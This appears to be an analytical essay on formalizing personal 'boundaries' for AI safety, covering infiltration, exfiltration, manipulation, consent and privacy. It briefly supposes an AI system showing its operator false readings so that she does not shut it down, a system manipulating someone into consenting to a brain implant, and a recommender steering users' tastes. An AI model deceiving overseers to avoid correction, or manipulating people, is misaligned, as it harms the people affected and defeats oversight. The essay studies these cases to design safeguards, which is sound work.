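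davidad adds that if the person is already effectively imprisoned, more concrete causes no additional prediction error. This creates a loophole for AI systems that act together. If two of them each build a wall around the house at the same time, and either wall would be enough, then removing one system's contribution leaves the person just as trapped. Neither has pierced the boundary on its own, though together they have.

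Some harms never reach the person. A commenter describes Bob, who wants to hurt Steve. Bob creates minds that Steve would care about and makes them suffer, without ever telling Steve. He relies on what he already remembers about Steve, so he takes no new information from him, and nothing inside Steve changes. Many people would say that Bob has wronged Steve, though one could also say that he has harmed only the minds he created. The example doesn't refute Lakin's claim, which is only that the absence of piercing captures "a good chunk" of what safety should mean.

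### Why count only what comes in

The view fits the worst things an AI system could do to a person. A bullet acts on the body without going through the senses, and a coil that sets someone's opinion acts on the mind in the same way. The view also fits physical coercion, because infiltration covers a person's actions as well as their thoughts. If someone grips another person's hand and signs a contract with it, the environment has directly controlled the second person's action, and that person's inside had no part in it.

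The view also makes an AI system responsible for what it does, rather than for every correlation it is part of. davidad's counterfactual excludes the shared-cause case because the AI system has done nothing to the juror in that case. The system could obey a prohibition on its own acts, but it might be unable to prevent its memory from matching somebody's mind.

This view leaves observers free to learn about a person. A doctor may infer an illness from the way a patient walks, and a teacher may guess what a pupil has misunderstood. An AI system often needs to know about people to leave them alone. A self-driving car, for example, would endanger a pedestrian if it could not predict where she was about to step. For a defender of this view, knowledge matters because of how someone uses it, and the rule applies when they use it to take control of the person.

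*«Boundaries», Part 3b* (Critch, 2022) applies boundaries to corrigibility, an AI system's cooperation when its creators intervene to correct it. Critch divides corrigibility into two requirements. The system must let humans reach into its internal processes, whether to stop an action, rewrite code or shut the system down. It must also not meddle so much with a person's perceptions, actions or thoughts that it diminishes their autonomy to decide whether to correct it. Garrabrant suggested including the second requirement.

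So the AI system has to open its own boundary while leaving the human's intact. A rule against influence coming in covers most of what Critch wants for the human's boundary. The system may also need to study its operators to understand what they are trying to correct, and this rule allows that.

But Critch's list includes perceptions, which keeping infiltration at 0 does not protect. Suppose an AI system shows its operator false readings so that she sees no reason to shut it down. Infiltration stays at 0 because the readings reach her through her eyes, which are a permitted route. She can still make up her mind, but the false readings have already determined what she will conclude.

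Another part of the same post suggests what has gone wrong. People choose their actions with the help of simplified models of the world. Critch's condition for a useful model is

T′(Abstr(w)) ≈ Abstr(T(w))

where w is the full state of the world, Abstr discards most of the detail, T is how the world really changes and T′ is how the person's model changes. Simplifying first and then predicting should give about the same answer as letting the world run and simplifying afterwards. An AI system that destroys this agreement takes away people's ability to choose actions for their effects, and Critch calls this a kind of boundary violation. It seems a fair description of what the false readings do to the operator, whose model of the machine no longer predicts what the machine will do. The description may be too broad for a prohibition, though, because inventions and honest surprises also break people's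 models.

### Manipulation through the senses

The false readings are an example of manipulation, and most manipulation works through the senses. A swindler speaks to the victim and a forger shows them a document, and honest people inform each other in the same ways. In the message case, an AI system's recommendation determined the juror's leaning through the senses, so the infiltration was 0, compared with 1 bit for the coil. The infiltration would be 0 whether the recommendation was sound advice or a trick.

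A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* puts the objection in terms of computer security, where an attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can try to get into a system. The commenter argues that it doesn't help people much to know that others can hijack them only through the attack surface, and not through an unforeseen side channel, because humans don't understand their own minds well enough to rule out weaknesses in the surface itself. If their surroundings were superintelligent and didn't filter what reached them, the only responsible course might be to "go completely blind for a very long time". Lakin agreed with much of this.

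davidad's definition does a little better, because a superstimulus would produce responses that the boundary model can't predict. But the model's standard of normality is what people already do to one another. A familiar manipulative technique has familiar effects, and the model predicts them well. davidad is frank about it: he describes the existing patterns in advertising as "already pretty bad" and calls this a weak point of the boundaries concept. He wants additional criteria for psychological harm, including superpersuasion, meaning persuasion far beyond human ability.

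One of his two suggested remedies is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with humans at all. Isolated supervisory AI systems of roughly human ability would examine each proposed action and reject any that they could interpret as a message with nontrivial content. This would stop superpersuasion, but it would also prevent most of what people want from AI systems, such as an explanation of a diagnosis. Another commenter thought such a ban was probably not a realistic option, because countries already use such systems against each other in economic warfare and advertisers have a direct incentive to violate boundaries. That commenter preferred tools that help people defend their own boundaries against anyone.

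The other remedy is a test for deception by the writer Mariven. According to *a criteron for deception*, a speaker deceives a hearer if she expects her statement to increase his surprise at learning the truth as she understands it. Suppose an AI system is confident that a defendant is innocent, and a juror thinks the chances are even. The system expects that a certain remark will lower the juror's estimate of innocence to one in four. The juror's surprise at learning that the defendant was innocent would then be 2 bits instead of 1, so the remark is deceptive. The test requires only that the speaker have a model of the world and a model of the hearer, not that she intend to deceive. A speaker who passes on a falsehood she believes does not count as deceiving anyone.

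The test can also catch misleading truths. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and tells them about real, recent crashes. If the speaker expects this to make the friend more surprised by a safe landing, the remarks are deceptive. But the test misses pressure that doesn't change beliefs, such as flattery or an appeal to guilt. davidad's own reservation is that the test requires modelling human mental states as beliefs about the world, which he considers not entirely accurate.

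### Counting influence by any route

A different response is to disregard the route the influence took. Carroll and colleagues characterize manipulation by four features, none of which depends on whether the influence goes through the senses: whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it intends to, whether people are unaware of the attempt, and whether it harms them.

They analyse incentives with causal influence diagrams, which add an AI system's decisions and goals to an ordinary causal diagram. The system has an incentive to control something if a path leads from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. For example, a recommender system, which picks what to show users of a website, may have an incentive to control their tastes if people with predictable tastes click more. A system may not act on an incentive it has, so intent is a separate question. They attribute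 intent to a system if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect an objective.

Carroll and colleagues use awareness to separate manipulation from persuasion and coercion. A person who knows that someone is influencing them is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent, and coerced if they don't. The infiltration view also misses most coercion, which works by threats. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of coercion as reducing the target's acceptable choices to one, which the victim then rationally chooses. A robber who says "your money or your life" uses ordinary speech and leaves the victim's reasoning in working order, so infiltration is 0.

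Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues reply that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and that many are useful only because they do. An AI tutor that chooses the order of a pupil's mathematics exercises has to change what the pupil believes, and the pupil may have asked for this. Defining a boundary violation as any inbound influence would have the same defect, because it would prohibit teaching.

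Narrowing the definition to harmful influence requires a baseline, and the obvious candidates are poor. If the baseline is the person as they were before, every change counts as harm, including learning the news. Carroll and colleagues discuss attempts to estimate how people would have changed without the AI system, but it isn't clear what would replace a recommender. The website might show posts at random or by date, or people might use a competitor. davidad's counterfactual has the same difficulty whenever an AI system is already part of ordinary life and "what if it had not acted" has several answers.

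Work on measuring manipulation now mostly defines it by how influence affects a person's reasoning. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models over several turns of conversation, draws on Carroll and colleagues in defining manipulation as strategic and covert influence that interferes with, overrides or bypasses rational deliberation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes manipulation, which compromises a person's reasoning, from rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence withstands their scrutiny. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out that covertness is a less reliable sign, since guilt trips can work on people who see exactly what is going on.

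Lakin could adopt this approach and keep the language of boundaries. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* describes a person's informational boundary as including their interpretation and cognition as well as their senses. With that boundary, a trick that gets past someone's judgement would be infiltration even though it came in through the ears. But somebody would have to decide which mental processes belong to the judgement and what it means to get past them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. People can agree much more easily on a boundary at the skin or the eye, but that boundary doesn't protect anyone from a persuasive liar.

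In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a training method that doesn't require judging which influences are good. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what one wants for it and deliberate action on it can easily do harm, as with a person's political beliefs. Their method trains an AI system to maximize its reward, excluding any reward that its actions produce by affecting the delicate part.

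Their simplest experiment has an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent does this and collects the 10. For a second agent, the designers treat the person's position as delicate and compute the reward as if the person always stayed on the path. Pushing the person then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, including an accidental push by the agent, the agent takes the short path. This resembles davidad's verdict on the bad trade, which permits someone to exploit a tendency they did not corrupt.

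The method removes the incentive to influence people, but influence can remain as a side effect. In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommender whose users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that unmotivated side effects are unlikely to be bad. In their example of an unstable case, the content that interests a user most also happens to radicalize them.

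A rule against infiltration would have no effect on that recommender, because it influences users only through what they see. Path-specific training at least stops the system from trying to change people's tastes, so it seems more useful against manipulation. It is weaker against physical harm, because it removes only one possible incentive for pushing someone into the river, whereas a boundary rule prohibits the push whatever the reason.

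### When the person opens the boundary

The infiltration view also prohibits too much. davidad's example is a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a cancerous tumour. The blade enters the body without going through the senses, so an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop it at the skin. The patient couldn't let the surgeon proceed unless the rules included some way for people to open their boundaries. Critch's answer is what davidad calls boundary protocols. davidad thinks these would be strictly better than his own version if they worked, but he doesn't see how to fill in the mathematics.

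*«Boundaries», Part 3a* contains the beginnings of such a protocol. In its example, two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, exchange DNA without a violation, because Bailey's own decision rule led Bailey to open its membrane. Infiltration is still positive, because Alex's DNA directly changes Bailey's inside while the membranes are open.

If Alex had torn the membrane, the same DNA might have entered and infiltration during the exchange might have been just as high, but the crossing would not have followed from Bailey's rule. An observer therefore has to look at the steps before a crossing, as well as the crossing itself, to tell whether it was a violation or permitted. Lakin's one-line definition leaves out those earlier steps, so the surgeon counts as a violator under it.

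Permission also has limits. Critch compares a well-behaved AI system to an electrician whom a householder lets in to do repairs. An electrician who rigged a broken thermostat to send messages from the householder's email account would have touched only electrical equipment, but gone beyond what the householder agreed to. Critch calls this agreed range the scope of the work. The surgeon's patient has likewise consented to the removal of a tumour, not to whatever else the surgeon might like to do during the operation.

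But consent can't repair the definition by itself, because an AI system can manipulate people into giving it. Suppose a system persuades someone to get a brain implant by misleading them about the benefits. The patient's decision rule is working normally when they sign the form, just as Bailey's was, and on Critch's test the operation violates nothing. An engineer who adds an exception for consent therefore needs a separate test for manipulation, such as Mariven's. Otherwise, a persuasive AI system could use the exception to get around the prohibition on physical intrusion as well.

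### Whether a covert scan pierces the boundary

All seven of davidad's verdicts concern things done to a person. Judging by its wording, his definition may also cover a device that reads someone's thoughts without changing anything in that person, but he doesn't discuss this case.

The boundary model has no arrow from a person's inside to the environment. A covert scanner adds one in the real world, because its record depends directly on what the person is thinking. In the juror's case, a boundary model that predicts the scanner's record from her remark alone has an average error of 0.469 bits. A model with the extra arrow has an error of 0, so switching on the scanner raises the gap by 0.469 bits, which equals the exfiltration. davidad's phrase "arbitrary causal dependencies crossing the boundary" does not specify a direction.

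The inference holds only if the boundary model's errors about the environment count as well as its errors about the person. His first clarification, which describes boundaries as partitions of a whole causal model, supports counting both. But he explains the verdict on speech entirely in terms of the senses and what gets past them. A reader who took the definition to be about predicting the person would conclude that the scanner does not pierce the boundary.

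An AI system that learned about the juror only from her remarks would not violate her boundary on either reading, because the boundary model already includes the route from her thoughts through her speech to the listener. On Lakin's definition, the scanner doesn't violate her boundary either, however much it has read, because it changes nothing inside her and infiltration is therefore 0.

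## The view that information going out also counts

Many people would object to a covert scan even if it didn't change them. Scott Garrabrant's account of boundaries supports that objection. A wall or a skin keeps physical objects in or out, and so keeps the inside independent of the outside. For something without a physical edge, such as an algorithm, the boundary consists only of that independence. In Garrabrant's view, stopping features of the outside from controlling the inside maintains the inside's free will, and keeping information in maintains its privacy.

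### Read and write permissions

*«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* divides a person's boundary in much the same way, into a unique ability to observe and a unique ability to control. Only you can have your experiences and control your actions. Another of Lakin's posts, *the natural boundaries between people*, begins with the example of an arm, which its owner can feel and move far better than anyone else can. Lakin compares the two abilities to permissions on a computer, where one program may be allowed to read a file, another to change it, and most to do neither.

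Mark Miller, a security researcher, worked on the object-capability model, a way of building software from "objects", small parts that each hold their own data. Duettmann (2023), in *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches*, explains that no object in such a system can directly read or tamper with the contents of another. It has to send a request, which the receiving object handles by its own internal logic. For example, a database can request a sorted copy of a list, but it can't sort the original list directly. Duettmann, who has worked with Miller on applying this approach to AI, compares it to consent between people.

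In Critch's terms, an object of this kind has zero infiltration and zero exfiltration. Requests arrive through its passive boundary and replies leave through its active one. Security engineers have good reason to treat unauthorized reading as seriously as unauthorized writing, because a program that can read a stored password can often use it to gain write access.

The model could also help limit reading that someone has agreed to. Under the principle of least authority, whoever receives a request gets only the rights needed to carry it out. Duettmann's example is a courier, who needs the parcel but not access to the house. An AI system that diagnoses epilepsy would likewise get the recordings that show seizures, but not general permission to decode the patient's thoughts.

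But a second program that gains write access to a file can change it, while one that gains only read access leaves the owner's file exactly as it was. Similarly, a woman whose thoughts a scanner records can still observe them as well as before, though she is no longer the only person who can. Someone who thinks that only inbound influence counts may reasonably ask why that should matter.

### What a readable person loses

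A poker player whose opponents can see her cards can still bet however she likes. Nobody has interfered with her decision rule, and infiltration is 0. But she can't bluff, because her bets no longer affect what the others believe about her hand.

The chain rule for mutual information, a standard identity, makes this loss exact. Take an observer who knows a person's surroundings and perceptions. What this observer learns about her inside over one time step divides into two parts:

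Mut(V; (A, P′, E′) | P, E) = Mut(V; A | P, E) + Mut((P′, E′); V | A, P, E)

The first term on the right is the information her actions reveal, which she can reduce by keeping a straight face. The last term is exfiltration. A perfect scanner fixes the total at all the information inside her boundary, so if her actions reveal less, exfiltration rises by the same amount. The juror's remark revealed 0.531 bits, and the scanner extracted the other 0.469. If she had said nothing, it would have extracted the whole bit.

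This also suggests that the smallest total across all the ways she could act would measure what the scanner takes from her better than exfiltration does. Without the scanner, this minimum is 0, because she could keep quiet. With the scanner, it is 1 bit, even if she is so candid that exfiltration is 0. Calculating this minimum requires knowing how she could have acted, which a record of what she did doesn't show.

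*Is Mental Privacy a Component of Personal Identity?* (Wajnerman Paz, 2021) gives a psychological version of the argument. A person can ordinarily grasp information about themselves, think about what it would mean to others, and decide whether, when and to whom to reveal it. Mind-reading technology bypasses this filter, making information available even when the person has decided to withhold it.

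Wajnerman Paz builds on the psychologist Irwin Altman, who in the 1970s described privacy as the regulation of a boundary and compared the boundary to a cell membrane that becomes more or less permeable. In Altman's account, people control both what they take in, such as other people's opinions, and what they let out, and they can fail by being too closed or too open. He thought the main function of this control was to let people work out who they are. Wajnerman Paz adds that people do so partly by telling others a story about themselves and seeing whether others accept it, so taking away their control over what they tell may interfere with their identity.

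The argument from identity is weaker for a covert scanner than for a known one. If the juror doesn't know that a machine is reading her, she keeps telling her story as before, and her listeners keep accepting or disputing it. The damage begins when somebody acts on the scan. An opponent of the two-sided view could say that the wrong is that later act, not the scan, but the poker player can no longer bluff even before anyone exploits what they saw.

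Open mind-reading is harmful in another way. *The Friendly Telepath Problems* summarizes the writer Valentine's idea about people who live with someone who can read their emotions and intentions, and who expect to be punished for what that person finds. Their minds reduce the danger, for example by distorting what they can discover about their own intentions. The hypothesis is plausible, and if it is right, reading someone can change them without any coil. Infiltration would still be 0, because the person being read learns about the reader through the senses.

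### What exfiltration counts

Critch's mathematics treats the two directions symmetrically. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* he pairs the decision rule, which ignores the environment, with a "situation rule", which predicts the next state of the environment and of the person's perceptions without using information about the person's inside. The situation rule works exactly when exfiltration is 0, as the decision rule does when infiltration is 0. For an organism to survive, both rules have to remain roughly valid. The decision rule fails if the organism's choices destroy the organism, and the situation rule fails if the environment stops being hospitable. Critch connects a lasting hospitable environment with having a niche.

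Garrabrant had been thinking about boundaries even more symmetrically, since a boundary that screens off the environment from the inside also screens off the inside from the environment. In a comment on Critch's post, he wrote that he had known this symmetry was a mistake, and that the post made clear to him how important a mistake it was. He still thought the theory did not yet need to treat agent and environment differently, as long as it tracked which way information flows.

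A symmetry between two formulas doesn't make the two crossings equally wrong. Exfiltration measures any effect of thoughts on the world that bypasses action, and some of these effects are welcome. Suppose a paralysed man has an implant that lets him move a cursor by thinking. The cursor depends directly on his thoughts, so exfiltration is positive, but the implant has given him a way to act. Redrawing the boundary to include the implant would bring exfiltration back to 0. But the reason for redrawing it is that he wants the implant there, and boundaries were supposed to be defined without reference to what people want.

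Exfiltration leaves out everything that a person's actions give away. *Is mind-reading an intrusion?* describes a colleague who puts small cues together almost instantly and realizes what you feel, however discreet you try to be. She has planted no cameras and opened no medical records, so exfiltration is 0, but the prospect of such a colleague might still make someone eager to work from home.

Critch's measure of exfiltration also leaves out much of what people reveal without choosing to. Critch's active boundary contains whatever the inside mainly controls, which includes blushing and sweating as well as speech. A lie detector that measures sweat therefore adds nothing to exfiltration, although the person may be trying hard to stay calm. The best argument for the two-sided view is about people's power to choose what they reveal, but Critch's measure depends on the route the information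 took.

Whether a brain recording counts as a leak depends on where the boundary lies. Wajnerman Paz lists a technique that tests whether a person recognizes something by looking for the P300, a brain response to consciously perceived things that scalp electrodes can detect. If the voltages at the scalp are part of the active boundary, the recording contains only the person's "actions" and exfiltration is 0. Otherwise, the same recording is a leak. Lakin's example of brain waves that spread into the surroundings depends on the voltages not being part of the active boundary.

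Another technique on the list detects someone's sexual preferences by showing them images too briefly for them to perceive consciously. The examiner uses an incoming influence to extract information. A rule against infiltration would allow the images because they arrive through the eyes, so only a rule about outgoing information could stop the test.

### Lakin's hesitation

Lakin has been reluctant to go this far. In the early footnote that equates low exfiltration with privacy, Lakin also doubts that anyone but the person concerned can reasonably prevent exfiltration. Lakin (2024), in *Agent membranes and causal distance*, suggests only that exfiltration "may also be useful to keep track of", with a question mark, and adds that this needs more thought. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* repeats both remarks. Yet both posts describe people as protecting their minds by filtering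 the information that comes in and goes out. According to the first, an agent tends to live when it can control both how it affects its environment and how its environment affects it.

The doubt in the footnote is reasonable for some leaks, such as body heat and the brain's weak electrical signals, which other people can't do much about. But a safety rule can forbid an AI system to run a scanner without making it responsible for every leak, just as a rule against shooting people is worth having even though nobody can guarantee that a person will never be shot. davidad's comparison with what would have happened otherwise also works here. An engineer would take the exfiltration that occurs if the system acts and subtract the exfiltration that would occur if it did not.

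With a scanner, the footnote's claim is nearly the reverse of the truth. A person can decline to speak but can't stop their brain from working, so only the scanner's operator can reasonably prevent the exfiltration. One reply under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* says that people should usually become less distractible instead of blaming others for distracting them. It makes an exception for someone who blows an airhorn in your ear, because self-defence isn't enough there. A brain scanner seems much closer to that case than to an ordinary distraction.

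Lakin's doubt makes more sense as a principle of computer security. By Lakin's account, Miller thinks safety comes from good security, not from the absence of threats. An engineer who expects attackers has to ask what the defender can do, since the attackers won't restrain themselves. A safety requirement for an AI system, however, is meant to restrain the potential attacker.

Information that a system picks up incidentally is harder to deal with. An AI system that monitors a patient's brain for seizures may be unable to avoid recording signs of what she is thinking about, and forbidding the recording would mean giving up the treatment. A rule could instead require the system to discard what it doesn't need, in line with the principle of least authority, though the exfiltration would already have happened.

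A month after those cautious remarks, Lakin gave a strong reason for counting exfiltration as a boundary violation. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue between the two, Lakin tells davidad that other agents are sovereign from your perspective only to the extent that you lack information about their internal state. If you had a detailed brain scan of someone and could simulate it, they would not be sovereign to you, and the boundaries abstraction would no longer work.

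davidad had just suggested a use for boundaries that would survive such a scan. An AI system could use them to identify the humans in the world, then treat those humans as players in a cooperative game. It would do so even if it knew their internals well enough to see them more naturally as NPCs, the scripted characters in a video game. He added that he hadn't thought much about the idea. But it separates how predictable a person is from how others should treat them, and Lakin's remark runs these together. People don't forfeit their claim to be left alone by becoming predictable.

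Exfiltration would in any case be a poor measure of the loss that Lakin describes. It is high at the moment of the scan, but if the simulation then stays in step with the person, exfiltration returns to 0, because an observer who knows the simulation already knows what the person is thinking. Copying an entire mind might therefore barely raise the average exfiltration over a lifetime.

### Before anyone looks

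Philosophers disagree about when a person loses privacy. On a control account, privacy is a kind of control over one's personal information, and a person can lose it as soon as others are able to take the information. On an access account, a person loses privacy only when someone gets the information.

The difference gained practical importance in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that the American and British intelligence agencies NSA and GCHQ were collecting internet and phone data on a huge scale. Macnish (2018), who favours the access account, points out in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post‐Snowden World* that the collection was a significant invasion of privacy if the control account is correct, but not an invasion on that scale if the access account is.

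Menges's *Did the NSA and GCHQ Diminish Our Privacy?* discusses threatened loss cases, in which someone could easily access information about another person but doesn't. Critics think it implausible that privacy has already diminished in these cases, and therefore reject control accounts of privacy. Menges replies with a version he calls source control. In this version, privacy depends on whether a person is the right kind of source of the flow of information about them. If no information flows to anyone, they have lost no privacy.

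Voluntary disclosure is a problem from the other side. A woman who tells everyone everything has exercised her control, but there is a sense in which she has little privacy left. Menges thinks a control theorist can reasonably hold that some ways of using one's control never cost a person any privacy. Exfiltration gives the same verdict, because whatever she says is part of her actions. In other cases it agrees with none of these accounts:

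| Situation | Simple control: has she lost privacy? | Source control | Access | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She tells everyone what she thinks | No | No | Yes | 0 |
| Someone aims a scanner at her but leaves it off | Yes | No | No | 0 |
| The scanner records her, but nobody opens the file | Yes | No | No | Positive |
| Someone opens the file | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 at this step |

The last two rows differ from the access account because Critch's environment includes machines as well as people. A thought counts as exfiltrated once it is on a disk, no matter who reads the disk. With bulk phone data, one can distinguish between a machine that stores a record and an analyst who reads it. But an AI system that can interpret a scan as it stores it needs no analyst, so recording and access happen together, and the access account gives much the same verdict as exfiltration.

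The choice of account matters most for a safety rule in the case of the switched-off scanner. Simple control is too strict a standard for an AI system, because a sufficiently capable system could always choose to read people and so would violate their privacy merely by existing. But ignoring the scanner until someone switches it on seems too lax. Lundgren offers a middle way, explaining the intuitions that support control accounts by appeal to a right against certain risks. The scanner has collected no information about her yet, but whoever installed it may have exposed her to a risk that she had a right not to bear.

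A single account may also be unable to answer every question. In a University of Amsterdam thesis that builds on the philosopher Carissa Véliz's work, Hernández (2025) argues that intuitions about privacy respond to both a descriptive notion, how much privacy someone has, and a separate normative one, the right to privacy. The woman who tells everyone everything has less privacy in the descriptive sense, but nobody has violated her rights. A safety rule needs the normative notion, but exfiltration is a number calculated from probabilities, so it is only descriptive.

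Even a good definition of control can work badly as a rule. Birnhack (2024), in *In Defense of Privacy-as-Control (Properly Understood)*, accepts that people have little control over their data, especially against corporations whose business depends on that data. Many scholars blame the idea of privacy as control for this, but Birnhack defends the idea. An AI system that scanned only people who had ticked a consent box would formally satisfy a control rule, even if they understood little of what it could read.

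### Where the information goes

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum takes a different approach in her theory of contextual integrity. In her view, people object to the flow of information about them only when it is inappropriate, meaning that it breaks the norms of the setting. Those norms cover who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind it is, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, if a patient tells her doctor in confidence that she drinks too much, the doctor can tell a specialist who is treating her without breaking the norms of medicine, but can't tell her employer.

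Exfiltration is 0 in both cases. The patient revealed her drinking through speech, which is an action, and the doctor, the specialist and the employer are all part of her environment. What they tell each other depends on information already outside her. Even if the information had come from a covert brain scan, selling the scan to an insurer would not increase exfiltration. Under contextual integrity, the sale would be a separate wrong, and probably a worse one than the scan.

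The number of bits is also a bad guide to how sensitive the information is. Suppose a scanner detects a disease that affects one person in a thousand. It extracts an average of only 0.011 bits per person, because nearly everyone is healthy, as one would have guessed. If it instead detected which of eight equally likely songs was going through someone's head, it would extract 3 bits, more than 250 times as many. A rule that allowed a hundredth of a bit per person as harmless would come close to letting an AI system identify everyone with the disease.

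This objection applies to any purely quantitative measure of leakage, because mutual information doesn't depend on what the variables mean. Suppose a patient's doctor has a record of her illness and her employer has a record of her hours. If they swapped records, the total information about her in the environment would stay the same, but both flows might now be wrong. An engineer could calculate a separate figure for each recipient and each kind of information and give some figures more weight, but the weights would have to come from the norms.

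Relying on norms gives up an advantage of boundaries, which Critch kept separate from social norms. Norms vary between societies and can be bad. If a society's norms allowed the police to read suspects' minds, a rule based on those norms would allow it too. Nissenbaum presumes that established norms are sound but lets critics argue that a different flow of information would better serve the purposes of the setting. That is sensible for hospitals, whose purposes people have had a long time to work out, but AI systems that can read brains have no such history.

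One way to supply the missing norms is to borrow them from organ transplantation. Wajnerman Paz describes a framework, taken up in a Chilean bill, that would treat brain data like organs for transplant. Nobody could collect the data unless the person had explicitly opted in. People could donate it for altruistic purposes, but nobody could trade it commercially, even with the person's consent. This is stricter than a control account, which would let people sell their own data. It also depends on a distinction between donation and sale that the amount of exfiltration doesn't capture, since a donated scan and a sold one contain the same number of bits.

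## The view that correlation is itself the crossing

Writers on boundaries often define them by independence. They seldom say that a correlation violates a person's boundary, but their definitions imply it. If a boundary consists of the inside being independent of the outside, then anything that makes the two depend on each other damages it, even if no signal goes in or out.

### Boundaries without physical objects

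Garrabrant describes two ways to identify an agent. One is to list the atoms inside it. The other is to list the states the agent could be in and the states everything else could be in, so that any state of the world combines one from each list. Listing atoms works well enough for a bacterium or a country, but not for a gene, an idea or an algorithm, which can exist in many places at once. Garrabrant expects such "informational organisms" to gain power relative to physical ones, so he wants a definition that relies on independence alone.

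In his account, a boundary can be thick, meaning that the inside and the outside overlap and the overlap is the boundary. Once the state of the overlap is fixed, any state of the inside compatible with it can occur with any compatible state of the outside. For example, the wall between two flats is part of both, so a hole in it is a fact about both. But once the state of the wall is fixed, the arrangement of furniture in one flat doesn't limit the arrangement in the other.

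This kind of independence concerns what is possible, not what is probable, although Garrabrant is happy for readers to think of the ordinary statistical kind. If a scanner reads a juror's leaning correctly 99 per cent of the time, every combination of leaning and record is still possible, so the two count as independent in this sense, yet the record carries 0.919 bits about her leaning. A rule against correlation therefore needs the statistical version.

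John Wentworth, another researcher who works with Markov blankets, also defines them by statistical independence. He was responding to *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Demski, 2023), which presents an argument by Sam Eisenstat. In the argument, each variable in a causal diagram describes one place at one time. If an animal always took the same route, it would occupy a fixed set of variables, and one could draw a blanket around them. But real animals turn left or right depending on what they see, so no fixed set contains the animal and nothing else. A diagram could include a variable that follows the animal, but whoever drew it would already have identified the animal without a blanket.

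Wentworth replied that a blanket can be any variable, however complicated, that makes one group of variables independent of another, and doesn't have to be a cut through a diagram. The temperature of the animal's skin, wherever the skin is, could be part of such a variable. Demski stopped endorsing his original argument, but pointed out that a blanket with no connection to a causal diagram might have no identifiable inputs or outputs, which Critch's theory requires. Wentworth's definition works better for creatures that move, but it doesn't help determine who acted on whom.

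### Prediction without a signal

Causal definitions have the most trouble with an environment that predicts an organism by running the same computation. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares such a predictor to a second calculator. If two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both add 6288 and 1048, anyone who sees 7336 on one display knows what is on the other. Neither calculator affects the other, and they need not have a common origin, since humans and aliens could discover arithmetic separately.

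Suppose a machine on another continent runs a juror's decision procedure on the same evidence. Nobody copied the procedure from her, and the two never communicate. Infiltration and exfiltration are both 0, because each side's next state follows from its own present state. Overwriting the machine's memory would not change her mind, so the flow from the machine to her is also 0. Anyone who reads the machine's verdict still knows hers, but only a definition based on correlation can count this as a breach of her boundary.

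Even that requires an unusual kind of correlation. If the evidence is fixed and the procedure involves no chance, each verdict has a probability of 1, so the ordinary mutual information between them is 0 too. The machine is informative only to an observer who hasn't worked out the result, just as the first calculator is informative only to someone who doesn't know the sum. Such an observer is uncertain about a logical fact, and standard probability theory leaves out this kind of uncertainty. Garrabrant sees studying it as part of the same project of extending concepts from physical organisms to informational ones.

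Yudkowsky and Soares ask how someone should act when such a copy exists. In their example, a woman and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000, and if both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, which ranks acts by their effects, she should defect, because her act can't change her twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each receives $1,000.

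Under functional decision theory, she should choose as if she were setting the output of the procedure they both follow. If the procedure's output is "cooperate", both twins cooperate, so she cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the twins "subjunctive dependence". *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains that adding the shared procedure to an ordinary causal diagram is not enough to produce this answer. An intervention on one twin's act cuts the arrow from the procedure to that act, so the other twin's act stays the same.

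Functional decision theory treats only some correlations this way. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss an imaginary lesion that makes people enjoy smoking and usually gives them cancer, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. Smoking and cancer are correlated, but the lesion doesn't evaluate anyone's choices, so quitting would protect nobody. They classify this correlation as merely statistical. Someone who accepted their theory would have a reason to worry about a machine that runs the juror's reasoning, but not about one that matches her by coincidence or through a common cause.

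This distinction is hard to draw exactly. The procedure could no more have a different output than 6288 + 1048 could have a different answer, so it is unclear how to reason about what would happen if it did. Yudkowsky and Soares say the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning is the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) likewise concludes that treating a twin's policy as a consequence of one's own would need something like a formal theory of logical causality.

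It is also unclear whether this dependence amounts to control. Leslie (1991) imagines a distant double who moves exactly as he does, and asks whether he throws two stones whenever he throws one, though he admits that it is easy to find grounds for denying this. In *Can you control the past*, you get a sentence onto your copy's whiteboard by writing it on yours. If this is control, your copy has just as much control over you, and neither of you seems to have wronged the other.

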